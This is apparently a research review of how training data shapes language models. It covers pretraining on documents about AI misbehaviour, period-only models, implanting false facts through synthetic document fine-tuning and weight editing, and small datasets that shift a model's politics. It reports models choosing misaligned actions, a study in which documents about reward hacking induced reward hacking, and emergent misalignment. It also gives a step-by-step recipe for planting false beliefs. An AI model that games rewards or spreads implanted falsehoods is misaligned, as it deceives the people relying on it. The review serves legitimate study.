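| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text was closer to having no preference than to having learned that AI systems are villains. Good examples produced a strong preference, while bad examples made little difference when spread throughout pretraining. But when Tice and colleagues put the bad examples only in the last billion tokens, the base model chose the misaligned action almost three quarters of the time. Good examples in the same position lowered the rate to about 1%. These results are hard to reconcile with a theory in which only the size of each dataset matters.

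All four models then had the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and about 260,000 preference pairs, which narrowed the differences between them but did not remove them. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time and the one with ordinary text 34%. The model with bad examples throughout pretraining ended up less misaligned than the one without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Models that saw the bad examples late remained worse than the ordinary model, at about 45%.

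Tice and colleagues also ran the neutral test that the work on elasticity lacked. They trained the post-trained models further on 1.86 million conversations about multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and the models generally stayed at their post-training levels. The version with bad examples is the most informative because post-training had moved it from 51% to 27%, leaving plenty of room to revert. An earlier draft of the paper reported reversion after a shorter run, but the longer run did not reproduce it.

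I think this is better evidence on reversion than the rebound curves, though it covers one type of behaviour in fairly small models. The behaviour is still not hard to change deliberately. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips made all four models broadly misaligned, and the good examples gave no consistent protection. Tice and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which frontier developers now use heavily.

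### The cost, and the objection to filtering

Adding good examples throughout pretraining lowered the average score on seven capability tests from 49% to 45%. Adding them only late lowered it to 47%. Scores fell from 85% to 74% on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, and from 66% to 55% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but only from 53% to 51% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Instruction following did not change. The good behaviour itself probably didn't cause the losses, because the model with bad examples did just as poorly on PIQA, at 54%. Tice and colleagues point out that the makers of the original corpus had tuned it on several of these tests, so adding almost anything might lower the scores. They trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

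Adding 1% of text did more than removing 9% because the good documents often describe an AI that considers the harmful option and then rejects it. Filtering leaves the model with hardly any examples of an AI in that situation. It removes some bad personas but does not supply a better one. Doing both brought the base model to 4%, compared with 9% for adding alone, but this advantage disappeared after post-training.

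Another possible reason is that the added documents resemble the test. Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but the fiction worked much less well. They acknowledge that the similarity between the documents and the questions may be the main reason for the difference. The textbook questions partly guard against this problem because no synthetic documents covered them specifically, but the textbook questions share the format and many of the themes of the article questions.

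Critics of filtering argue that it would damage the model's knowledge. Most of the information about why a particular action by an AI is harmful is in text about AI. A filtered model might therefore find a way to cheat during reward training and lack the context to recognise it as cheating. It would also be less useful for safety research or advising governments on AI.

Tice and colleagues largely accept this. They used the filter to find out whether text about AI matters, and they recommend adding good examples to unfiltered text instead, because the small benefit of filtering does not justify the risk of losing useful data. They would still consider removing narrow topics, such as how developers monitor a model's reasoning. The filtered model averaged 48% on the capability tests, only one point below the ordinary model, but very few of those questions concern AI, so the score is weak evidence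 for or against the objection.

### Models trained only on old text

A more drastic change is to leave out all text written after a certain date. Historians and social scientists would like to use models trained this way to study how people of a period wrote and thought, without hindsight. Telling a modern model to imitate the period is far cheaper than training a new one, so it matters whether imitation works as well.

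*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) compared GPT-4o with GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. Both continued passages from books of 1905–1914, and a separate model estimated when each continuation was written. GPT-4o's prompt gave the book's date and asked for the same style, but the estimated dates of its continuations still peaked in the twenty-first century. The paper compared the estimated dates with those of authentic passages using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence. The divergence was 0.310 for GPT-4o and 0.006 for GPT-1914. Giving GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one did not help, but fine-tuning the smaller GPT-4o-mini on about two thousand passages reduced the divergence to 0.002.

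Expert readers were better than the dating model at telling imitations from authentic text. Underwood and colleagues chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as beri-beri, which writers of the time often blamed on a fungus rather than on diet. They showed the readers four answers to a question and asked which one came from the period. The readers picked the authentic passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and GPT-4o-mini's 4%. The test did not include GPT-1914, whose prose sounds right for the period but is much less coherent than GPT-4o's.

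*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and a "modern twin" with the same architecture trained on web text. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests both models and several commercial ones on 866 questions drawn from texts of 1831–1930. Each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopaedia of 1897.

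They scored open models by checking whether the model gave the authentic answer a higher probability than wrong or anachronistic ones. They also let models write answers freely and had Claude compare these with authentic ones. The table shows the scores for filling gaps in a text, writing in period style, and answering questions of knowledge and inference. Authentic answers average 90 for free writing in period style.

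| Model | Scored by | Filling gaps | Writing in period | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | Probability | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Modern twin, base | Probability | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Probability | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |
| Talkie, post-trained | Free writing | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o | Free writing | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Free writing | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 |
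| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | Free writing | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Free writing | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Talkie's probabilities fit the period best, and its training text is the likely reason, since its twin has the same architecture. But in free writing, GPT-6 Astra, which was trained on the whole modern web, does far better than Talkie, and its answers fall within about four years of the requested date on average. Underwood and colleagues say these answers are still recognisable as pastiche, with too many "thees" and "thous" in the dialogue and women who are more pious than those in the real texts.

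The two scores matter for different uses. A historian who wants to know how common an opinion was in 1910 needs the model's probabilities to match those of the period's writing, so one good imitation is not enough. None of the models is accurate enough for this yet. A modern model with information about the Victorians is now better at conversing as a plausible Victorian than a model trained on little besides Victorian writing.

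Steering a model can improve one kind of fidelity while reducing another, as fine-tuning GPT-4.1 shows. Its score for how closely its style resembles authentic human writing rose from 12 to 88 out of 100. It also became better at writing in period, but much worse at filling gaps and somewhat worse on knowledge.

### What period models lose, and what still gets in

Talkie was trained with as much computation as its modern twin but did worse on standard knowledge tests. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy.

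Some of the remaining gap for period models probably comes from transcription errors rather than the age of the text. Software has to transcribe old books from page images, and Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

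Modern tests also put these models at a disadvantage. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. It scored 36% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, while the smaller modern model Qwen3-4B scored 66%. Luo and colleagues then kept only the questions on timeless subjects and rewrote some of them in nineteenth-century prose. On this version, TypewriterLM scored 40% and Qwen 54%, which narrowed the gap from 30 percentage points to 14.

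Period models also do surprisingly badly on questions about historical events before their cutoff. TypewriterLM gave the right year and some correct detail for at most 6% of events, and Talkie for 35%. Luo and colleagues kept only events that a modern model could identify, which favours those people remember today, but a score of 6% still suggests that TypewriterLM is too small or was trained on too little text.

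The cutoff also fails to keep out all later text. Talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and it has some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM produced details of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to periodicals that library catalogues list under the year they began, which let later volumes pass the filter. Such leaks were rare, at less than 1% of later events for every model they tested. Attitudes from after the cutoff could get in the same way, but they are harder to check than facts, and nobody has a good test for them.

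Post-training can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues taught Talkie to converse using examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias, but then used Claude to judge its answers, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after this training. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing only answers built from the words of a source passage written before 1914 and a short list of function words. The better of their two versions won 46.5% of direct comparisons with GPT-1900, a period model less than half its size that was fine-tuned on answers that modern models wrote freely.

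## Teaching a model facts that contradict what it has read

Period models lack modern knowledge because they were not trained on modern text. A harder case is a model trained first on the truth and then on something false. This case tests the argument against steering more cleanly than politics does, because each claim has a known right answer and can contradict the original training text slightly or flagrantly.

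In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in the post-trained model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They sorted the facts by how plausible they should be to the model.

| Group | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | An uprising against the Assad regime in December 2024 failed |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 |
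| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends. Facts in the first group therefore don't contradict anything the model has read, so only the other three groups test the argument.

### Synthetic document fine-tuning

The most successful method imitates pretraining. Anthropic researchers published an earlier version in 2025, called synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). The method works as follows for the Kansas claim.

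1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. In this one the amendment passes by 52% to 48%, helped by high turnout in rural counties, and a six-week abortion ban takes effect.
2. Have a language model list types of document (news reports, textbooks, academic papers), think of specific documents of each type, write them and then revise them. Slocum and colleagues made 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for each fact, at a cost of roughly $80.
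3. Put the same short tag at the start of every document, and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. Train the model to predict the next token of all this text, as in pretraining, but without training it to produce the tag.

The last two steps are there to stop the model from bringing up Kansas in every conversation.

Slocum and colleagues also tested which features of the documents mattered. Agreeing with the premise and repeating it bluntly helped most. It made no difference whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all. Variety hardly affected answers to direct questions, but models trained on paraphrases of the premise were much worse at drawing consequences from it than models trained on varied documents.

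Warnings had little effect. In one experiment, every document began with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, but this weakened the model's belief only in the egregious facts. Implantation failed, however, when the model was trained on conversations whose instructions told it to pretend the claims were true. Once those instructions were removed, the model gave the true answers again. The persona reading explains this quite well, since what a character says while openly pretending is no evidence of what the ordinary assistant would say.

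### Prompting and editing the weights

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with two methods that need less compute. One was prompting, which leaves the model itself unchanged. For each fact, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) and used the best one.

The other method edits the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They used AlphaEdit, which treats one layer of the model as a lookup table. A matrix W in that layer turns a vector k, representing a subject such as the capital of France, into a vector that leads to the answer "Paris". The editor looks for a change Δ such that

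(W + Δ)k = v and ΔK = 0,

where v leads to "Rome" and the columns of K represent text whose facts should stay the same. The second condition is meant to protect the model's other knowledge. Slocum and colleagues computed it from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

This kind of edit suits replacing one name with another. To implant the Kansas story, they had to break it into single statements, and the edited model did not connect these into one account. Adding more versions of each statement did not consistently help. Protecting the model's other knowledge may also make it harder to implant a new fact fully. A model that treated Rome as the capital of France would also have to change its answers about where the French parliament meets, and an edit that disturbs nothing else can't change those answers.

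### Tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. They measure it in three ways.

One test is whether the model uses the fact without a reminder. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F might have to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at their usual temperature. Another model judges whether each answer is consistent with the false fact or the true one.

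The researchers next test whether the model still accepts the fact when challenged. They tell the model that it was just fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also ask it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, have Claude argue against the claim for four turns, or give the model more time to reason.

The last test looks at the model's internal activity. A truth probe is a simple formula that takes the list of numbers h inside the model at the end of a statement and computes

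probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

The researchers choose w and b so that the formula correctly sorts ordinary statements into true and false, then apply it to the implanted claim. In a stricter version, they search for a formula that separates implanted false facts from true statements, some of them also implanted, and test it on an implanted false fact left out of the search. If that formula also classifies the fact as true, no formula of this simple form distinguishes it from real knowledge.

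### Results by plausibility

Under SDF, the results followed plausibility closely.

| Group | Used in tasks and reasoning | Survives challenge | Passes the stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Yes | Yes | All |
| Before the cutoff | Yes | Yes | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle | Yes | Mostly | Generally not |
| Egregious | Less often | Often not | Generally not |

Prompting did about as well as SDF when the model only had to use a fact, but it lost most of its effect when the model was challenged. Weight editing did poorly throughout.

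The after-cutoff row overstates the effect of training, because the real events were surprising, so the unmodified model already tended to favour the false versions. The stricter probe's results also call for some caution, because Slocum and colleagues ran it on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a probe can detect a false fact for reasons other than the model's disbelief. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe seems to have responded to this difference.

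The best predictor of success was how likely the original model was to give the false answer on multiple-choice questions, which accounted for about 60% of the variation on most tests. This resembles the reward formula's result that rare answers are harder to make likely, although SDF uses no reward. Less plausible facts also needed more text. The model usually came to believe a fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, but belief in the egregious facts was still rising at 40,000. One of these was that programmers routinely use an "ignore below" comment to make reviewers skip code. The model's answers agreed with this claim 80% of the time after training on 40,000 different documents, but only 50% of the time after the same amount of training on 2,000 repeated documents.

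Larger models were no harder to change. Across several model families, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in the implanted facts stayed level or rose with size. Facts implanted in English also carried over fully to Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

The gravity example is the most useful one for the argument against steering. After training, the model applied the inverse cube law when solving physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. Training had changed the answer the model ordinarily gave without erasing what it had learned before.

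### The Kansas vote under questioning

In reality, about 59% of Kansas voters rejected the amendment. The claim about this vote is the easiest to follow because Slocum and colleagues publish the answers of all three altered models.

The researchers told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false. The SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed, 52% to 48%, while the prompted and edited models answered that it had failed. The researchers then attributed the false account to a different model and asked what was wrong with it. The SDF model raised a minor objection about the status of the six-week ban and repeated that the amendment had passed, whereas the prompted model gave the true result.

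The debate went the same way, but it was a weaker challenge than it sounds, because in the published exchange with the SDF model Claude never mentioned that voters had rejected the amendment. Claude argued that such a narrow win could hardly have had such immediate legal effects. The SDF model answered with more details from the premise, including turnout in Camden County, a county that does not exist in Kansas. The prompted model eventually conceded that its story did not add up, but it did not give the real result.

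The Kansas fact was also one of six used to test longer reasoning in the reasoning model Qwen3-32B. Up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference on average, and the model switched positions partway through in at most 10% of cases. In the cake example, Slocum and colleagues show the model writing that 350°F is common advice but still answering 450°F.

Evidence weakened belief in the implanted facts more than argument did. Belief fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed true account. But a search result with the false account moved the unmodified model about as far in the other direction, so the drop doesn't prove that the implanted beliefs were shallow.

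The Kansas claim belongs to the group in which three out of five facts passed the stricter probe. The ordinary probe is less informative because it also classified facts supplied in a prompt as true, even though the prompted model gave the real Kansas result when the researchers told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false.

### Belief or role-play

A model could pass many of these tests by role-playing someone who believes the claim. According to *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, a post on LessWrong, current measures cannot distinguish role-play from belief. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against role-play. In scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm, a model instructed to pretend abandoned subtle and before-cutoff claims much more often than an SDF model did. According to the post, testing with harmful beliefs is only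 slightly better, because models will sometimes role-play those too.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, translated the model's internal activity into words and counted how many of the top ten were words like "false" or "wrong". The original Qwen3-8B averaged 0.53 such words when it had just read a false fact in its prompt, and 0.01 for a true fact. An SDF model averaged 0.01 for the false fact it was trained on and 0.32 for other false facts. So its internal activity still reflected falsehood in general, but no longer for the claim it was trained on.

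The main aim of one study was to make prompting work as well as synthetic document finetuning (SDF). The researchers trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each fact in a special tag before its document, and then put new facts in the tag. On simple questions, the share of answers that used the new fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86% with ten thousand training facts. After being told twice that it was wrong, the trained model still held to the fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

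It may not extend to stronger models. In Qwen3.6-27B, the share stayed at or below 20%, because the model usually mentioned that the fact came from its prompt. Reinforcement learning against such mentions improved the smaller model's scores, but Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that it also trained the model on what the test measures.

### What one false fact costs

If the argument against steering is right, a model taught the wrong result for Kansas should also become less accurate on other subjects, but such losses were mostly small. Sutradhar and Roger made 25 SDF models from Qwen3-8B, each taught one false fact, and found no change beyond chance on tests of general knowledge, graduate-level science and school mathematics.

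They did find damage that those tests don't measure. They asked the models whether things were real or fictional, using real names, famous fictional names such as Hogwarts, and invented names such as orrenite, a made-up mineral. The table shows the average probability the models gave to "real".

| Things asked about | Original model | After SDF on one fact | Trained on facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
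| Real | 94.6% | 96.3% | 95.8% |
| Famous fiction | 0.2% | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| Made up for the test | 0.8% | 34.3% | 11.6% |

The models kept their knowledge of real things but became much more willing to accept nonexistent things as real. Synthetic documents are full of invented people, studies and institutions presented as real, so the training may have taught the models to accept unfamiliar names in general, along with the false fact. Sutradhar and Roger used 10,000 documents per fact and apparently no ordinary web pages, so training that mixes in web pages might do less harm.

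Damage to neighbouring facts is harder to define, because some of them ought to change. If astronomers had found a new planet, textbooks would need updating, but the boiling point of water would be the same. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses probes to measure both kinds of belief in two small Llama 3 models, for three false facts. The post reports that unrelated beliefs also shifted in the model with 3 billion parameters. The model with 8 billion mostly kept its unrelated beliefs, but the new fact spread less reliably to the beliefs that should have followed from it. This suggests a tradeoff between changing related beliefs and preserving unrelated ones, though three facts are too few to establish a pattern. Sutradhar and Roger cite earlier evidence that editing a model's weights can harm its general abilities, which AlphaEdit's second condition is meant to prevent.

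The most visible side effect is that the model mentions the new fact where it isn't relevant. Slocum and colleagues trained one model to believe that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had done very well in trials and won a unanimous vote from an official advisory committee. The model then brought up Relyvrio when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. The web pages and the tag greatly reduced such mentions, though they were still somewhat more common than in the original model. A KL penalty for departing from the original model on ordinary text also helped, but only at very high settings, and less than the tag did. Using 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 reduced the mentions too, but also weakened the belief.

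### From facts to values

Slocum and colleagues tested isolated factual claims and say that values may behave differently. Most of their tests require a claim that is either true or false. A model can't find the factual error in "the state should put stability before free expression", and it is not obvious what a truth probe's result would mean for that statement. It would still make sense to test whether the model applies a value consistently in new situations and keeps to it under pressure.

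Values may be easier to implant than the egregious facts, which were fragile because they conflicted with a great deal of other knowledge, such as the length of a year or the way ovens work. A political value seldom conflicts with other knowledge, and many people in the training text usually hold it, so its starting probability is rarely close to zero. Standards that depend on false claims are harder to implant. An official line that ranks stability above free expression is like a plausible fact, in that it conflicts with little else the model knows. An official line that denies a well-documented event may leave the truth in the model, as the gravity example did.

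Early evidence suggests that documents can change a model's values and conduct as well as its factual beliefs. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained a model on documents that discuss whether Claude tends to exploit flaws in its scoring, but don't show it doing so. The trained model exploited such flaws more or less often, depending on the documents. This seems to differ from the Kansas case because a statement about how the model behaves can become true when the model learns it, so the training need not make the model less accurate.

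In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification (the developer's description of how a model should behave) before training them on example answers. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents described different specifications, because the examples were consistent with more than one set of values.

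The evidence is less clear on how far an implanted value spreads. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted less on questions further from the training topics, but the training still affected their results on a test of gender bias.

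## Small political datasets that shift a model's whole outlook

If the persona reading is correct, training a model on one opinion should also shift related ones. Openly political data can't test this well, because they already cover most of those related opinions. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, for example, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) fine-tuned three open models on politicians' statements, party manifestos and bills. The models came to represent five positions from progressive left to conservative right, and naming the ideology in the prompt added little.

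Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used much narrower data in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on small sets of answers, each set about one subject, and the model's answers moved left or right on subjects the data never mentioned. They call this ideological generalisation.

### The training data

The main datasets use the same 200 technical questions about economics. For each question, Claude wrote a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer in the same dry academic prose. For example, on what determines the best tax base, the right-leaning answer stresses how taxes on capital discourage investment, while the left-leaning answer stresses how much capital the richest people own. Claude was instructed to avoid parties, politicians, culture-war topics and moral language. A separate copy of GPT-4.1 was trained on each set of answers.

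Other datasets covered different subjects:

- 100 short questions about music, answered by a fan of country or by a fan of hip-hop, pop and indie
- 100 questions about food safety, with accurate answers, accurate answers in the voice of a wellness magazine, or false answers
- 50 to 62 questions of the kind a company might really use, on business finance, staff management or selling supplements

All of them passed OpenAI's moderation check for training data. But the music answers are slightly political. When asked what to play for children, the country fan recommends songs with "lyrics that aren't filthy", which expresses a moral attitude as well as a taste.

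### How far the shift spread

Graham and colleagues measure breadth, meaning the range of untrained subjects on which a model's answers move. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). The shift on a question p is

Δ(p) = s̄(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄(p, original model),

where s̄ is the average score over several answers to the same question. They then averaged the shifts within ten subjects, including criminal justice, medicine, the environment and history before 1900.

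The original GPT-4.1 averaged about 0.58, slightly left of the midpoint. Training on right-leaning economics answers lowered the average by 0.20, and training on left-leaning ones raised it by 0.20, with significant shifts in all ten subjects. Training on balanced answers lowered it by 0.05. Answers about holidays, food and other everyday choices also shifted, mostly by less, while answers about hobbies such as jigsaw puzzles barely changed. The pattern was almost the same with judges from other model families and in a test without a judge, in which models chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. The original model chose the left-leaning answer 70% of the time, compared with 42% for the model trained on right-leaning economics and 86% for the model trained on left-leaning economics.

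The country-music answers had an even larger effect on some tests. On the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting advice application, the original model agreed most with the Greens, at 86%, and only 24% with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the Bundestag. After training on 100 answers about music, it agreed 89% with the AfD. Training on the two music datasets took fewer than 39,000 tokens in total, whereas implanting one false fact in Llama 3.3 70B usually took between one and five million. The models and methods differ, but the size of the gap suggests that making a model favor a different existing outlook takes far less training data than adding a new belief.

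Part of the effect looks like word association. Graham and colleagues also asked the models about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork. Models trained on right-leaning economics chose right, clockwise or starboard somewhat more often than before, and those trained on left-leaning economics chose them less often. A conservative persona picked up from the training text would not explain choosing starboard more often.

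### What the arithmetic test missed

Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts to draw out extreme right-wing views and 85 to draw out extreme left-wing views, and scored the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1. Another 40 prompts were written as if by users with dangerous delusions or plans, such as tapering off insulin. For these, a higher score means the model pushed back more. The last column of the table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems.

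| Training data | Right-wing extremity | Left-wing extremity | Pushback on delusions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 94.6% |
| Economics, right-leaning | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 94.1% |
| Economics, balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 94.8% |
| Economics, left-leaning | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 94.5% |
| Business finance, right-leaning | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 94.7% |
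| Country music | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 95.5% |
| Food safety, wellness voice | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 94.5% |
| Supplement marketing | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 95.5% |
| Food safety, false answers | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 78.4% |

Every model except the one trained on false food advice scored within one percentage point of the original on arithmetic. The country-music model scored slightly higher than the original, but when asked about Jewish people, it put their share of Congress at 40% (the true figure is about 6%). A version of the right-leaning economics model, trained on the same arguments in a chattier tone, produced the claim that genes explain most of the gap in IQ scores between Black and White Americans, which Graham and colleagues class as pseudoscience. Other published examples are weaker evidence. For instance, the left-leaning model defended political violence in response to a prompt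 for the strongest case for violent revolution.

A maths test can't detect this kind of loss, because people of all political views give the same answers to arithmetic problems. Suppose the model is a mixture of characters, so that

P(answer) = Σ w(c) · P(answer | c),

where w(c) is the weight of character c. Training raises the weight of one group of characters from 30% to 70%. If both groups solve 95% of arithmetic problems, the score stays at 95% whatever the weights. But if the favoured group repeats a certain false statistic 45% of the time and the other group 5%, the model's error rate on that statistic rises from 17% to 33%. Detecting the loss requires questions that have a known answer and on which the characters disagree. Graham and colleagues scored political lean, extremity and pushback, but did not run a factual test of this sort, so the size of the loss in accuracy is unknown.

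Pushback on delusions fell by more than 0.1 in only five of the twenty fine-tuned models, and it rose in the models trained on right-leaning and left-leaning academic economics. Balanced economics raised right-wing extremity as much as right-leaning economics did, and right-leaning economics also raised left-wing extremity, which doesn't fit a simple left–right identity. Many kinds of fine-tuning weaken a model's safety training, which may explain some of this. In a later run with more samples, the right-wing extremity scores were 0.40 for right-leaning economics, 0.29 for balanced economics and 0.14 for the original model, which fits an effect of ideology better.

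Training on these datasets sometimes made the model's answers more like people's. Graham and colleagues measured how closely each model's answers matched the American public's on 1,506 Pew Research Center survey questions, with 1 as a perfect match. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.688. Training on either right-leaning or balanced economics raised the score to 0.708, while left-leaning economics lowered it to 0.669 and country music lowered it to 0.644. GPT-4.1 started to the left of the public, so a small move to the right brought it closer, but a large one took it too far right.

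### Moving left took less than moving right

The second measure, amplification, compares fine-tuning with few-shot prompting, which puts a few examples in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the economics answers and told it to keep the same perspective and values on every topic.

| Examples | Economics, fine-tuned | Economics, prompted | Ten other subjects, fine-tuned | Ten other subjects, prompted |
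|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | −0.26 | −0.21 | −0.20 | −0.01 |
| Left-leaning | +0.24 | +0.17 | +0.20 | +0.15 |

They conclude that prompting can show, with little compute, the direction in which fine-tuning will move a model. That holds for the left-leaning examples, which produced about three quarters of the wider shift when used only as prompts. The right-leaning examples changed the answers on economics but hardly any others, so a developer relying on prompting would have missed most of fine-tuning's effect.

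Diluting the data also weakened the rightward shift more than the leftward one. When Graham and colleagues mixed the economics answers with an equal number of ordinary answers about programming and everyday tasks, the leftward shift fell by half, to +0.10, and remained significant in all ten subjects. The rightward shift almost disappeared, at −0.02, and remained significant in two. The researchers attribute this difference to the model's initial lean to the left. Rightward training would then work against the model's default, so it would need more evidence and be easier to undo.

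But even the rightward training, which went against GPT-4.1's usual answers, followed correlations the model had already learned from its training text. Six models from six companies sorted the music answers and the forced-choice options into left and right without seeing Graham and colleagues' labels, and matched those labels 92% of the time. The link between country music and conservatism must therefore already have been in their training text.

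The effect was smaller and less consistent in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Right-leaning economics answers shifted it by −0.04 and left-leaning ones by +0.09, but balanced answers shifted it by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning answers did. The effect does not depend on Claude's writing, however. Training GPT-4.1 on published explainers from right-wing and left-wing think tanks also shifted it in the expected directions, by −0.07 and +0.11, though that material was openly political.

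### Emergent misalignment and a failed prediction

Ideological generalisation resembles emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrowly harmful, such as insecure code, gives malicious answers on unrelated subjects. A common explanation is that the examples imply a certain kind of author, and the model can fit them more easily by adopting that author's whole character than by learning a narrow rule. Insecure code is recognisably bad, so a developer could screen for it, but the economics answers are defensible one by one and passed the moderation check.

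Training on a cultural cue does not always shift a model's politics in the expected direction. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen 2.5 32B to name favourite sports teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states. Terry chose nine political questions in advance and predicted that the Southern copy would become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal. Instead, both changed in much the same way, becoming more supportive of both gun rights and abortion. The original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9, but the trained copies sometimes gave a 1 and then explained that marriage equality is a basic human right.

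The critic of the persona account had asked for advance predictions like this one, and it failed. The test was poor in some respects, since the training data consisted of a single question with about a hundred different answers, which reveals little about the character giving them. Terry suggests that the training may only have taught the models to state opinions, or made them less coherent.

Zhang, Yang and Wu (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, distinguish neurons that affect a model's stance on many political topics from neurons that affect only one. Inhibiting 5% of neurons during fine-tuning reduced the spread of the stance shift to other topics by about 20% on average and kept the intended change. The shared neurons therefore contribute to the spread, but most of it remained.

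### Reward models trained on truth

If political training can make a model less accurate, training for accuracy might also change its politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. They first tested three existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences, and all three gave higher scores to left-leaning statements.

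Human preferences reflect many things at once, so Fulay and colleagues then trained reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They trained Pythia base models of three sizes, up to 6.9 billion parameters, on four sets of facts: TruthfulQA, claims checked against Wikipedia, school science questions, and simple facts generated by language models. To measure political lean, they had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on matching topics. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and larger models usually leaned further left.

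Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the lean. The first was political content in the facts, but this made up only about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other sets, and the lean remained after they removed it. The second was that false statements and right-leaning ones might share stylistic features, such as more negatives, which a model could learn to penalise. A very simple model that used only three-word sequences reproduced the lean on the generated facts but not consistently on the other three sets. They left the cause open.

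Later work has extended the finding more than it has explained it. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found that larger chatbots also leaned further left on the Wahl-O-Mat. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) argues that any honest and harmless model must lean left, because avoiding harm and discrimination is a progressive priority and denial of climate change or vaccine efficacy is more common on the far right. On this view, the lean results from accuracy, and developers should not try to remove it.

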